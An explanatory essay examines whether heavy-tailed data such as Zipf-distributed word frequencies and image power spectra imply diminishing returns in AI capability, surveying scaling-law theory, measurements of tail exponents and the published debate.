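# Do heavy-tailed data imply diminishing returns in AI capability?

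## The argument from heavy tails to diminishing returns

Neural scaling laws are empirical relationships between a machine-learning system's error and the number of training examples, the number of adjustable parameters, and the amount of computation. As these resources grow over many orders of magnitude, the error falls smoothly but slowly. Researchers disagree about why, and one explanation is that some items in the training data are far more common than others. A few words, such as "the" and "of", account for much of any English text, while most words are rare. If a system has to learn the rare items as well as the common ones, and the rare ones together matter a good deal, then each further improvement should need far more data than the last. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, call this a popular suggestion and give word frequencies and the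 statistics of natural images as its standard examples. Many people go further and conclude that the abilities of AI systems must also improve less and less.

### Terms

A power law is a relation of the form y = c·x^(-e). It is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and halving y always requires multiplying x by the same factor, 2^(1/e). If e is 1/2, y halves each time x quadruples.

Zipf's law is a power law that relates an item's frequency to its rank. If we rank the items in a collection from most to least common, the item of rank k has a frequency proportional to k^-(1+a), where a is the tail exponent. For words, a is close to zero, so the hundredth most common word appears roughly a hundredth as often as the most common one. *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling* (2026) derives the law from an ordinary power-law distribution of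 sizes. An item's rank is the number of items at least as large as it is, so a graph of size by rank is a graph of how many items reach each size, with the axes swapped.

A distribution has a heavy tail when its rare items together keep a substantial share of the total. Under Zipf's law with a = 0.5, the items beyond the hundredth make up about 8% of all occurrences, and those beyond the ten-thousandth about 0.8%. A smaller a means a heavier tail. By contrast, if each item were half as common as the one before it, the items beyond the hundredth would make up less than one part in 10^30 of the total, and a learner could ignore them.

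Researchers describe image data by its spectrum, the list of variances along independent directions from largest to smallest, because images are not made up of countable items. For example, people's heights and arm lengths vary mostly along one direction, overall size, and a little along another, having long arms for one's height, so the spectrum might be 95, 5. For photographs, the directions are patterns of light and dark. Coarse patterns account for most of the variance, and a long tail of finer ones accounts for the rest.

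Loss is the average surprise of a model's predictions on unseen data, measured at the correct next token or label. A token is a word or a fragment of one. If a model gave the correct word a probability of 1/4, the surprise is 2 bits; at a probability of 1/2, it is 1 bit. Some loss is unavoidable when outcomes are random. Someone who predicts heads with probability 3/4 at every toss of a fair coin has a loss of about 1.2 bits per toss, but even a perfect forecaster has a loss of 1 bit. The difference of about 0.2 bits is the reducible loss, the part that learning can remove.

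A learning curve gives error or loss as a function of the number of training examples, P. If a program mislabels 20% of photographs after 1,000 examples and 10% after 4,000, those are two points on its learning curve. The scaling exponent is the power with which reducible loss falls as data, parameters or compute grow. For this program it would be 1/2, provided the trend continues and all of the error is reducible.

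### The three steps

The argument runs as follows:

1. The data are heavy-tailed.
2. So the loss falls as a power law with a small exponent.
3. So gains in capability shrink.

A simple model makes the move from step 1 to step 2 plausible. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, considers a learner that meets one situation after another and masters each the first time it appears. If there are K equally likely situations, the share still unmastered after P examples falls exponentially, as about e^(-P/K). If the frequencies follow Zipf's law, the share falls as P^(-a/(1+a)), a power law that Marcus Hutter had also derived for machine learning in 2021. The exponent depends only on the data, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. Halving the unmastered share takes 4 times the data when a = 1, 8 times when a = 0.5, and 2,048 times when a = 0.1. A heavy tail therefore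 supports pessimism only if it is very heavy.

Each step of the argument can fail independently of the others. Data in some domains may have no heavy tail. Where they do, learning may still be quick if the learner can work out rare cases from parts it already knows. For example, almost no pair of ten-digit numbers appears in any textbook, so a pupil who memorised sums one at a time would fail on nearly every new one, but a pupil who knows the hundred one-digit sums and how to carry can do them all. Novikov grants that the model of situations represents neither transfer of skill nor generalisation. Finally, the loss may fall slowly while the system's abilities grow fast. Cutting the chance of an error from 2% to 1% per action roughly doubles the length of job that a system can finish without one.

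The argument's conclusion can be true even if one of its steps is false. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small language-model-style networks on random walks through a graph that contained no power laws, and the loss still fell as a power law. So showing that the data have no heavy tail would not be enough to show that learning is fast.

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) gives the most careful defence of the second step. It splits the step into smaller links and proves each under stated assumptions. Zipf's law leads to Heaps' law, which says that the number of distinct words in a text grows as a power of its length. Heaps' law leads to Hilberg's hypothesis, which says roughly that the amount of learnable structure in a text also grows as a power of its length. Hilberg's hypothesis then leads to a lower bound on the loss of any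 model with limited data, whatever its architecture. The link from Heaps' law to Hilberg's hypothesis looks the most vulnerable, because it requires every new item to bring a fact that nobody could have inferred from the earlier items. Telephone numbers meet that condition, but sums of ten-digit numbers don't, because anyone who has learned addition can work them out. Much of the dispute about heavy tails is over whether most knowledge is more like telephone numbers or more like sums.

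### What "diminishing returns" can mean

People use "diminishing returns" for at least three claims. The weakest is that each added example helps less than the last. A stronger one is that each halving of error requires multiplying resources by a constant factor, as in a power law. The strongest is that no amount of data will raise performance above some ceiling. The table gives the number of examples needed to reach a given error on three invented curves, all starting at 40% error with 1,000 examples.

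| Error | Exponential curve | Power law with exponent 1/3 | The same power law above a 15% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 8,000 | 125,000 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 64,000 | never |
| 5% | 4,000 | 512,000 | never |

On the exponential curve, the first extra thousand examples remove 20 percentage points of error, the next thousand remove 10, and the next thousand remove 5. Returns diminish, but engineers would still be happy with this curve because the error falls to 0.04% by 11,000 examples. The power law needs about a trillion examples to reach the same error.

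When heavy tails have the effect described in step 2, they support only the claim that loss follows a power law. Under a pure power law, loss keeps falling toward zero, so any ceiling on capability must come from something else. In language modelling, it usually comes from the constant E in the fitted formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the floor on loss. The formula is named after Chinchilla, a 2022 language model. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) points out that at large enough budgets the formula's predicted loss levels off at E, and the split of the budget between parameters and data then makes no difference.

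It is less clear whether a floor under the loss also limits ability. A contributor to the online discussion *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes* cited experiments in which classifiers built from generative models kept improving as the loss approached its floor. If researchers fit the floor by varying the amount of data while holding the model's size fixed, it also includes loss that comes from the model's limited size rather than the randomness of the data. A bigger model can remove that part.

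Leaving out the floor also affects the power-law claim, because it changes the estimated exponent. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.6 is floor, and training on 8 times as much data lowers the loss to 1.8. The reducible part has halved, from 0.4 to 0.2, so the exponent is 1/3. Someone who ignores the floor would see a 10% improvement, calculate an exponent of 0.05, and conclude that halving the loss would take nearly 900,000 times as much data. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that in practice, ignoring the floor can understate exponents by more than a factor of two.

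### Who draws the pessimistic conclusion

That calculation is close to the centre of a current disagreement. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, put the exponents of language models at 0.05 to 0.10. At 0.1, halving the loss takes 2^10 = 1,024 times the resources, and they call such a regime unsustainable. They trace the small exponents to the number of dimensions that the data occupy, not to word frequencies, so they argue for steps 2 and 3 without step 1. They acknowledge the floor but reply that it dominates the total loss at the size of current models, which keeps the effective exponent small. Their arithmetic is right, but if the floor is the randomness of text, a model that has reached it has nothing more to learn about predicting that text, and it seems odd to count this as inefficiency.

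Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, separate the loss floor from the reducible loss and find exponents of about 1/3 for data and 1/6 for compute. Halving the reducible loss then takes 8 times the data or 64 times the compute, which are large increases but far less than a factor of a million. They also reject step 2 as an explanation for the exponents. They think the exponents come from general features of how these networks learn, and that the frequencies in the data mostly change the constants in front of the power laws.

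Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) argued directly from the heavy tail in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They counted how often 4,029 concepts appear in the training sets of 34 models that handle images and text, and found that each equal gain in performance on a concept required multiplying its frequency by the same factor. Since most concepts are rare, they concluded that the models do not learn them properly, and that a way to achieve general ability at this scale has yet to be found.

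The economist Scott Sumner reached a similar view without analyzing data in Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*, written in November 2024 after press reports that OpenAI was disappointed with its new model, Orion. Sumner wrote that someone who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks and then reads a hundred more would probably not know even twice as much economics. Others start from the published curves. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Toby Ord stresses that halving the loss took about a million times the compute in the original 2020 data. According to the "meek models" argument, shrinking returns will let cheaply trained systems catch up with expensive ones.

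The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied to Sumner in the comments that everyone in the field already knew returns to data diminish steeply, and that researchers had measured the effect in detail and used the measurements to design their models. "The returns have always diminished, right from the start," Gwern wrote. In *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, Gwern therefore reserves the phrase for progress worse than the known power laws predict. On the power law in the table, 64,000 examples should bring the error down to 10%. A system stuck at 14% would show diminishing returns in this stricter sense, but one that reached 10% would not, however much the data cost. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern's essay on OpenAI's GPT-3, reported that a vast increase in size had not run into the diminishing returns many expected. This would contradict the reply to Sumner if the phrase were taken in the weaker sense,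 so the essay is easier to understand with the stricter one.

Gwern also observed that the rumours about Orion did not make clear what had gone wrong. The model might have predicted text worse than the power law implied. It might have predicted text as well as expected but failed to improve on tests of reasoning, or done well on the tests but failed to impress its users. Only poor text prediction would count against the forecast in step 2, while the other two possibilities concern the relation between loss and ability in step 3.

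### Which evidence bears on which step

Step 1 is a matter of measurement. Researchers can count words, compute the spectra of images and collect the lengths of proofs.

Step 2 is harder to test, because different causes can produce learning curves of the same shape. Novikov shows that a heavy tail of situations, a power-law spectrum and a mixture of fast and slow learners can all produce the same power law. Solvable models show what a heavy tail would do if it were the cause. For instance, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, calculate how the loss falls with the width of a model that predicts each token from the one before it, when token frequencies follow Zipf's law. Researchers can then add or remove the tail in controlled experiments and check whether the curve changes. A stricter test is to predict a real learning curve from measurements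 of text alone. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, did so with no adjustable constants. They measured how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance and how much uncertainty about the next token remains as the context grows, and did not use a table of word frequencies. Trained models' performance on rare facts and on new combinations of familiar parts provides another kind of evidence.

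In addition to loss curves, settling step 3 requires measurements of ability, such as the length of the tasks that systems complete, their results in formal mathematics, and the record of frontier models up to the end of 2026.

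## What has been measured in text and images

Text and photographs both have heavy tails, so step 1 of the argument holds for the two kinds of data its supporters cite most. The tail exponent a is less certain, and it matters because a learner that masters items one at a time needs far more data as a approaches zero.

### Word frequencies

Under the original form of Zipf's law, a word's frequency is proportional to 1/rank, so a = 0. Beyond some rank, frequencies have to fall faster than this, because "the" makes up about 7% of English text and 7% × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) exceeds 100% after about a million distinct words.

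In *Stochastic model for the vocabulary growth in natural languages*, Gerlach and Altmann (2012) looked for that point in Google Books, which has several million scanned books and more than 100 billion words. Of the seven heavy-tailed curves they tried, the best for English was a pair of power laws that meet at rank 7,873, with a = 0 up to that rank and a = 0.77 beyond it. On this curve, the hundred most common words make up 48% of English text, the words beyond rank 7,873 make up 12%, and those beyond the millionth make up 0.3%. If a learner has to see each rare word once to learn it, halving the share of unfamiliar words takes about 5 times as much data.

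Petersen, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2012), in *Languages cool as they expand*, also used Google Books and found a similar break in seven languages. For common words, a ranges from -0.07 to 0.10. For rare words they measured a different exponent, and they warn that the usual formula for converting it to a applies only to common words. Using the formula anyway gives a ≈ 0.37 for rare English words, and halving would then take 13 times the data instead of 5. The tail exponent is therefore uncertain by a factor of two even for the same collection of books.

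Some of what is in the tail is not worth learning. Petersen and colleagues found technical terms and new words there, but also numbers, spelling variants and scanning errors. Gerlach and Altmann removed some of this noise by keeping only strings of letters that occurred at least 41 times.

The shape of the tail also depends on what one counts. Williams, Lessard and colleagues (2015), in *Zipf's law holds for phrases, not words*, found that the law holds over only three or four powers of ten in rank for words, but over as many as nine for phrases. Barkeshli and colleagues studied web text split into the tokens of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They found the standard Zipf curve for single tokens and a broken power law for pairs of neighbouring tokens. Predicting learning from frequencies therefore requires first deciding whether a model learns words, tokens, phrases or something else,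 which can't be determined from the frequency tables.

### New words and longer contexts

Under Heaps' law, a text of M words contains roughly M^λ distinct words, with λ below 1. This follows from Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is proportional to its rank raised to the power −(1+a). After M words, a reader has met most of the words whose frequency is above 1/M. Those are the words up to rank M^(1/(1+a)), so λ = 1/(1+a). *Zipf's Law Leads to Heaps' Law* (2010) derives this for any growing system with a stable Zipf exponent and a > 0, without assuming a particular random process.

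The table compares the prediction, based on Gerlach and Altmann's curves, with the growth that Petersen and colleagues measured.

| Language | Rank at the break | a beyond the break | Share of text beyond the break | Predicted λ | Measured λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7,873 | 0.77 | 12% | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| French | 8,208 | 0.78 | 12% | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Spanish | 8,757 | 0.78 | 12% | 0.56 | 0.51 |
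| German | 19,863 | 0.62 | 13% | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Russian | 62,238 | 0.94 | 8% | 0.52 | 0.65 |

The agreement is good except for Russian. Russian has many inflected forms, and both groups counted them as separate words, so its break comes late and much of the available text lies before it. The double power law was also only the second-best fit for German and Russian.

With λ = 0.56, ten times as much text contains about 3.6 times as many distinct words. Gerlach and Altmann saw no sign that this growth stops. Their English data contained 4.3 million distinct words, and when they simulated languages with total vocabularies 2 to 100 times larger, the growth curves were too similar to distinguish using the data. For practical purposes the vocabulary is infinite, so a learner will never see every word.

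Heaps' law describes how new words appear as a text gets longer, while Hilberg's hypothesis describes how well the earlier text predicts what comes next. Under the hypothesis, the total uncertainty of a text of t symbols is about ht + A·t^β, where h is the uncertainty per symbol that remains however much context a reader has, and β is between 0 and 1. The uncertainty of the next symbol is the slope of this curve, h + Aβ·t^(β-1). The part above h shrinks slowly as the context gets longer. Halving it takes 4 times the context if β = 0.5, and 32 times if β = 0.8.

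According to Dębowski, Hilberg's estimate of β = 0.5 came from Claude Shannon's experiments of the 1950s, which used contexts of at most 100 symbols. Later researchers ran a compression program over corpora of billions of tokens. The program predicts each symbol from what followed earlier occurrences of the same recent string. They found β ≈ 0.8 in languages with very different grammars and scripts, a regularity Dębowski considers more uniform across languages than Zipf's or Heaps' law. However, the true β could be lower than 0.8, because a compressor can only overestimate the uncertainty of a text, and the mistakes it makes while it is still learning add to the estimate.

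### The power spectrum of images

For photographs, the equivalent of a frequency table is the power spectrum. Computing it takes five steps:

1. Turn each photograph into a grid of brightness values and subtract the average brightness.
2. Use a Fourier transform to write the grid as a sum of gratings, which are patterns of smooth light and dark stripes. Each grating has a spatial frequency f (the number of light-dark cycles across the picture), an orientation, a strength, and a phase, which fixes where the stripes lie.
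3. Square the strength of each grating to get its power, which is its contribution to the variance in brightness.
4. Average the power over all orientations with the same f, and then over many photographs.
5. Plot average power against f on logarithmic axes and measure the slope.

David Field reported in 1987 that power in images of natural scenes falls roughly as 1/f², where f is spatial frequency, which gives a slope of about -2 on log-log axes. In 1994, Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek found a slope of about -1.8 in photographs of woodland.

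An exponent of 2 in spatial frequency is equivalent to Zipf's law, which has an exponent of 1 in rank. To compare them, gratings are ranked by power, just as words are ranked by how often they occur. Pictures are two-dimensional, so the number of gratings with frequency below f grows as f². A grating's rank k is therefore proportional to f², and power that falls as 1/f² falls as 1/k. This corresponds to a = 0, the same value as for common words.

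So every doubling of frequency adds the same amount of variance. A picture 1,024 pixels wide spans nine doublings, from 1 cycle to 512, and each holds about 11% of the variance. Halving the resolution removes three quarters of the gratings but only the last 11% of the variance. The tail of fine detail is heavy, but it ends at the limit of the camera's resolution.

Many image models first compress a picture into tokens from a fixed list of codes. *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (2026) cites measurements in which such tokens roughly follow Zipf's and Heaps' laws.

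### Testing a power law

Most of these claims started with a straight line on logarithmic axes, which is weak evidence. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew 100 random values each from a power law, an exponential and a lognormal, and all three samples looked roughly straight on such axes. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, bends so gradually on these axes that it can pass for a line over several powers of ten. Fitting a line to a histogram can also give the wrong exponent. For artificial data with a true exponent of 2.5, it gave about 1.5.

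Plots of word frequencies have another flaw, which Piantadosi (2014), in *Zipf's word frequency law in natural language*, calls a serious error of data visualization. Researchers usually take a word's rank and its frequency from the same count. If all words were equally common, some would still turn up more often by chance, and ranking them by those counts would produce a smoothly falling curve. The remedy is to split the text at random, then take ranks from one half and frequencies from the other. In this example, the curve would then be flat.

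Clauset and colleagues propose a three-step test for a power law. The first step estimates the exponent by maximum likelihood, along with the smallest value from which the power law applies. The second generates many artificial data sets from the fitted law and checks how many deviate further from a power law than the real data do. If 10% or fewer do, the test rejects the power law. The third compares the likelihood of the data under the power law and under alternatives such as the lognormal.

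Word counts from *Moby Dick* pass the second step easily, at 49%, with an exponent that converts to a ≈ 0.05. The third step rules out an exponential but not a lognormal, which fits slightly worse than the power law by a margin that chance could easily produce. Clauset and colleagues still call word frequency the only truly convincing power law among their 24 data sets, which seems generous. Seven of the 24 fail the second step, including earthquakes, wealth and links between web sites.

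Zipf's law does less well in tests on larger samples. *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2016) tested three versions of the law on more than 30,000 books from Project Gutenberg, and the best version fitted a little over 40% of them. Gerlach and Altmann rejected all seven of their curves, including the double power law, on the whole of Google Books, with p-values below 10^-15. Even a tiny deviation is detectable in 100 billion words. Piantadosi found that word frequencies in American English rise above and fall below the fitted curve in a regular pattern, even among the 25 most common words, and concluded that no simple formula is strictly right.

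This makes extrapolation risky, though it doesn't cast doubt on the heavy tail itself. Clauset and colleagues point out that two curves that agree wherever there are data can differ enormously further out. A lognormal tail keeps getting steeper, so a learner that had to work through it item by item would eventually do better than a power law fitted to the common items predicts.

### What the tail reveals about the task

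The psychologist George Miller observed in 1957 that a monkey at a typewriter would also produce text that follows Zipf's law. If the monkey hits each of 26 letters and the space bar with equal probability, each additional letter multiplies the number of possible words by 26 and divides each word's frequency by 27. Frequency therefore falls as rank to the power -(ln 27/ln 26), so a is about 0.01.

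A learner that memorised the monkey's words one at a time would need about 10^26 times as much text to halve the share of words it had never seen. But a learner that predicted single keystrokes would have only 27 probabilities to estimate, and would have almost nothing left to learn after a few thousand keystrokes. The frequency table is the same for both learners, so the table alone isn't enough to predict whether learning will be slow.

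This matters for language models because the tokens they read are also pieces cut from longer strings. *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that token frequencies would have a power-law tail even if the text were random, and that Zipf-like curves should count only as a baseline. Piantadosi split real English text at the letter "e" instead of at spaces, and the frequencies of the resulting meaningless fragments still roughly followed Zipf's law.

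Human language doesn't get its tail from random typing, though. Davis Howes replied to Miller in 1968 that people choose whole words for their meaning rather than typing letters at random. Piantadosi collects evidence that meaning shapes frequency. In English, Russian and Italian, for instance, the frequency of a number word is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number. Hilberg's hypothesis also separates human language from random typing. Dębowski notes that it fails for any source without memory, and the monkey has none, since earlier keystrokes never help to predict the next one.

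A less trivial source of heavy tails is a random grammar. De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, studies grammars with two kinds of rule. One kind replaces a hidden symbol (something like "noun phrase") with two others. The other turns a hidden symbol into a word. Every rule gets a random weight, and an adjustable parameter controls how unequal the weights are. When they are unequal enough, a small set of preferred rules are used most of the time, and the sentences follow both Heaps' and Zipf's laws. With a finite vocabulary, the word frequencies are lognormal, but so close to a power law that the exponent changes by only about 0.1 over several powers of ten.

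De Giuli used published data, mainly on vocabulary growth, to set the parameters for seven languages, and then predicted how the frequencies of rare words are distributed. The predictions fell within the error bars of Petersen and colleagues' measurements for every language except French, where the prediction fell just outside them.

A heavy tail is compatible with a source that builds every sentence from reusable parts, and may be a by-product of one. De Giuli's model is weaker evidence that composition causes the tail, because in its formulas the tail's exponent depends on the size of the vocabulary and on how unequal the weights of the word-producing rules are, and hardly depends on the rules that combine phrases. Such a grammar might also be hard to learn. De Giuli infers about 10,000 hidden symbols for English, which allows 10^12 possible rules for combining them, though speakers may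 use only a fraction of these.

Word frequencies are also averages over contexts, while a language model predicts each word in a particular context. Piantadosi's example is "Dallas", which is more likely in a conversation about Lyndon Johnson than in one about Carl Sagan. A word can be rare overall and still be easy to predict where it occurs, so its frequency rank is a poor guide to how much it adds to the loss.

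The power spectrum of images leaves out even more, because step 3 of the calculation discards the phases. Shifting each grating's stripes in a photograph by a different random amount, while keeping the grating's strength, produces an image that has the same power spectrum but looks like a patch of cloud. The objects disappear because an edge exists only where many gratings line up. Conversely, whitening a photograph, which means giving all its gratings equal strength, removes the heavy tail but leaves the outlines of objects recognisable.

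## Counting theories, in which each item must be seen to be learned

Counting theories assume that a learner gains the minimum from each example, learning that example and nothing else. Under this assumption, step 2 of the argument holds, and the exponent of the learning curve follows from the exponent of the tail.

### A learner that only memorises

In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) looked for the simplest learner that could reproduce the power laws reported for neural networks. In his model, items arrive at random, each with a fixed label. The learner stores every item it sees with its label. It gives the stored label when an item comes up again and fails when an item is new.

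Suppose item k makes up a share f_k of the data. The chance that it is missing from P independent examples is (1 - f_k)^P, and the chance that it comes up next is f_k. Multiplying the two and adding up over all items gives the expected error:

error(P) = Σ_k f_k (1 - f_k)^P

With K equally common items, every f_k is 1/K, so the sum is (1 - 1/K)^P, or about e^(-P/K). Each halving of the error then takes about 0.69K more examples. With 1,000 items, that is about 690 more examples, whether the error is falling from 40% to 20% or from 0.4% to 0.2%.

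Under Zipf's law the items differ too much for such a simple sum, but there is a shortcut. The factor (1 - f_k)^P is close to 0 for items much more common than one in P, and close to 1 for items much rarer than that. So the learner has seen nearly everything on one side of the line and almost nothing on the other, and its error is roughly the total share of the items rarer than one in P. The exponent follows in three steps:

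1. Since f_k is proportional to k^-(1+a), it falls to 1/P at a rank proportional to P^(1/(1+a)).
2. The items beyond rank k have a combined share proportional to k^-a.
3. Putting the rank from step 1 into step 2 gives an error proportional to P^(-a/(1+a)).

The greatest common divisor of two random whole numbers, for example, follows Zipf's law with a = 1. The divisor is 1 for about 61% of pairs, 2 for about 15%, and k for a share of 0.61/k². Suppose a learner can recognise a divisor only after seeing a pair that has it. After 10,000 pairs, it has probably seen most divisors up to 78, where the frequency falls to one in 10,000. Divisors above 78 account for 0.8% of pairs, close to the 0.7% error given by the full sum over all divisors. After 40,000 pairs, the cutoff has moved to 156 and the error has halved.

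| Frequencies of the items | Error after P examples | Examples needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| K equally common items | about e^(-P/K) | 0.69K more |
| Each item half as common as the one before | about 1.4/P | 2 times as many |
| Zipf's law with a = 1 | proportional to P^-0.50 | 4 times as many |
| Zipf's law with a = 0.24 | proportional to P^-0.19 | 36 times as many |

The second row has no heavy tail, but its learning curve is still a power law. Hutter shows that some kind of power law appears whenever the list of items is infinite, although the exponent is usually 1 for thin tails. A straight learning curve on logarithmic axes is therefore evidence of a heavy tail only if its exponent is well below 1. Statistical models with a fixed number of parameters also give exponents of 1/2 or 1, because estimates improve with sample size. Hutter infers from this that the smaller exponents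 of neural networks require data of unbounded complexity, where there is always more to learn.

Hutter also applied the formula to the first 20,469 words of a book from the Calgary Corpus, a collection of files for testing compression programs. More than half of the distinct words occur only once. The resulting curve is close to a power law over a moderate range, but later falls faster because the learner eventually runs out of new words in the finite sample. Noisy labels add a floor and a term for estimation error, but don't change the Zipf exponent.

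The learner never generalises. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model" but maintains that it captures a true cause of the scaling laws.

### Skills in place of words

A language model does more than store words, so a realistic counting theory needs a different kind of item. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the items are skills, which it calls quanta. A quantum can be a fact, a small algorithm or a habit of prediction. The paper assumes that a network has either learned a quantum completely or not at all, that well-trained networks learn the most useful quanta first, and that the frequencies with which the quanta are needed to predict text follow Zipf's law.

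If a network has learned the first n quanta, its reducible loss is proportional to the share of text that needs the others, which falls as n^-a. The exponent for each resource depends on how n grows with it:

- **Parameters.** If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the network, and the exponent is a.
- **Data.** If the network needs a fixed number of examples of a quantum to learn it, n grows as P^(1/(1+a)), and the exponent is a/(1+a), as in Hutter's model.
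- **Training steps.** If the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, the exponent is again a/(1+a).

In this model, the reducible loss falls more slowly with data than with parameters. Halving it takes 2 times the parameters or 4 times the data when a = 1, and 18 times the parameters or 36 times the data when a = 0.24. The factor for data is twice the factor for parameters for any value of a.

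To check the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial data set of 500 tasks with a = 0.4. Each input contains a code for the task, followed by 100 random bits. The answer depends on whether three of those bits, a different three for each task, contain an odd or an even number of ones. Small networks learned each task quite suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average over all tasks fell smoothly, in line with the theory. So a smooth power law can be the average of hundreds of sudden changes. But knowing the three bits for one task is practically no help with another, so the experiment's design built in the no-transfer assumption.

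The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues followed the loss on individual tokens across the open Pythia models, which have 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. The loss dropped at one particular model size on some tokens, but improved at several sizes on most. They suggest that the tokens with gradual improvement draw on several quanta at once, but concede that a smooth process with no discrete units might be a simpler explanation.

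They also tried to find the quanta and count them. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, they computed the gradient, the direction in which training on that token would push each parameter. They then used a clustering program to group tokens with similar gradients, which presumably rely on the same mechanism in the network. Many of the clusters made sense, such as one that contained continuations of numbered sequences. When they ranked the clusters by size, the slope was -1.24, which corresponds to a = 0.24. The loss curve had an exponent of 0.083, so the theory predicted a slope of -1.083.

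Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty of their slope at 0.2 or more and count the result as agreement, but a margin that wide makes the test very loose. Halving the reducible loss takes 5 times the parameters if a = 0.44, the upper end of the margin, 18 times if a = 0.24, and about 4,200 times if a = 0.083. The cluster sizes are therefore consistent with both mildly and extremely diminishing returns.

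*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) reaches the same two exponents from a percolation model, in which random links join data points into clusters of very unequal size. Networks in this model learn many quanta gradually and in parallel, so the exponents don't depend on sudden learning.

The idea that parameters and data each limit the number of skills also has some support. The Chinchilla formula adds a term for parameters to a term for data, so extra data should lower the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. But if a small model cannot hold more skills, extra data should barely lower its loss. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters repeatedly on 100 to 400 million distinct tokens, and found that a shortage of data did hurt the larger models more.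 A formula they derived from the skill theory, with a gradual transition between the two limits, fitted much better than Chinchilla's and better than Michaud's own joint formula. This is evidence for the bottlenecks, but not for skills being separate or following Zipf's law, since other theories could have bottlenecks too.

### A limit for every learner

Hutter's and Michaud's results describe particular learners, and a cleverer one might do better. Dębowski avoids this limitation by proving a chain of theorems about the text itself. His main example is the Santa Fe process, an artificial source of text in which every token is a statement such as "fact 17 is true". How often each fact comes up follows Zipf's law. One coin toss per fact permanently decides whether it is true, so the text never contradicts itself. No learner, however clever, can predict whether a fact is true at its first mention,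 but any learner with a good memory can predict it afterwards.

With β = 1/(1+a), the chain runs as follows:

1. Zipf's law puts a lower limit on the combined share of rare items. Items with frequency below p hold at least a constant times p^(1-β) of the total.
2. New items must therefore keep turning up. After t tokens, the rate at which they do so is at least proportional to t^-(1-β), which is a version of Heaps' law. The bound is weaker if items come in bursts, as words do.
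3. If each new item carries at least a fixed amount of information that the earlier items don't reveal, the uncertainty of the next stretch of text exceeds its floor by at least that amount times the rate of new items. This is a version of Hilberg's hypothesis.
4. No model can predict text better than its uncertainty allows. A model trained on t tokens therefore has a reducible loss that falls no faster than t^-(1-β) in the worst case over later stretches of text.

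A similar argument about how much information a model can store limits its exponent for parameters to (1-β)/β. In terms of a, the two limits are a/(1+a) and a, the same as the exponents in the quantization model. Here, though, they are upper limits, and a real system may learn more slowly. Dębowski's treatment of compute is less secure because the proof represents computing effort as an amount of information, a step Dębowski regards as fragile.

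Taking β = 0.8 from the compression experiments gives ceilings of 0.2 for the data exponent and 0.25 for the parameter exponent. OpenAI's 2020 measurements were well below these ceilings, at 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters, but they don't account for the loss floor. Liu and Gore's exponent of about 1/3 for the reducible loss would exceed the data ceiling unless the true β is at most 2/3. The true β may well be that low, because compression programs overestimate uncertainty. If it isn't, one of the theorems' assumptions is wrong for real text, most likely the one in step 3.

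The unpredictable part of a new item may be trivial. Dębowski points out that step 3 could hold merely because the spellings of words are arbitrary. If so, the part of the loss that falls most slowly would come largely from unfamiliar names and words, and reducing it might do little to improve a model's reasoning.

### When the shortage is room, not examples

A heavy tail can also slow learning in a model that has seen plenty of data but has too few parameters. Enoch and Dohmatob isolate this effect in a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it. With a vocabulary of d tokens, a full bigram model is a table of d² numbers. They shrink it by giving every token a fixed random list of N numbers and training the model to turn that list into a prediction, which takes only N·d parameters. When N is smaller than the number of distinct tokens in the data, the tokens have to share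 the available room and interfere with one another. (Crowding of this kind, called superposition, can produce power laws even without a heavy tail.)

The extra error has two parts. One comes from chance variation in the token counts and shrinks as the data grow. The other comes from the narrow bottleneck, and more data does not remove it. Both disappear once N reaches the number of distinct tokens.

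Enoch and Dohmatob compared their formulas with experiments on two collections of English text, WikiText-2 (2 million tokens, vocabulary of 33,277) and OpenWebText (2.1 billion tokens, vocabulary of 50,257). They report a close match across different vocabularies, sample sizes and widths. The measured token frequencies fall as rank to the power -0.935 and -0.944 respectively, so a is about -0.06 in both. Hutter's formula assumes an endless list of items and is meaningless for negative a, so the equations must include the vocabulary size.

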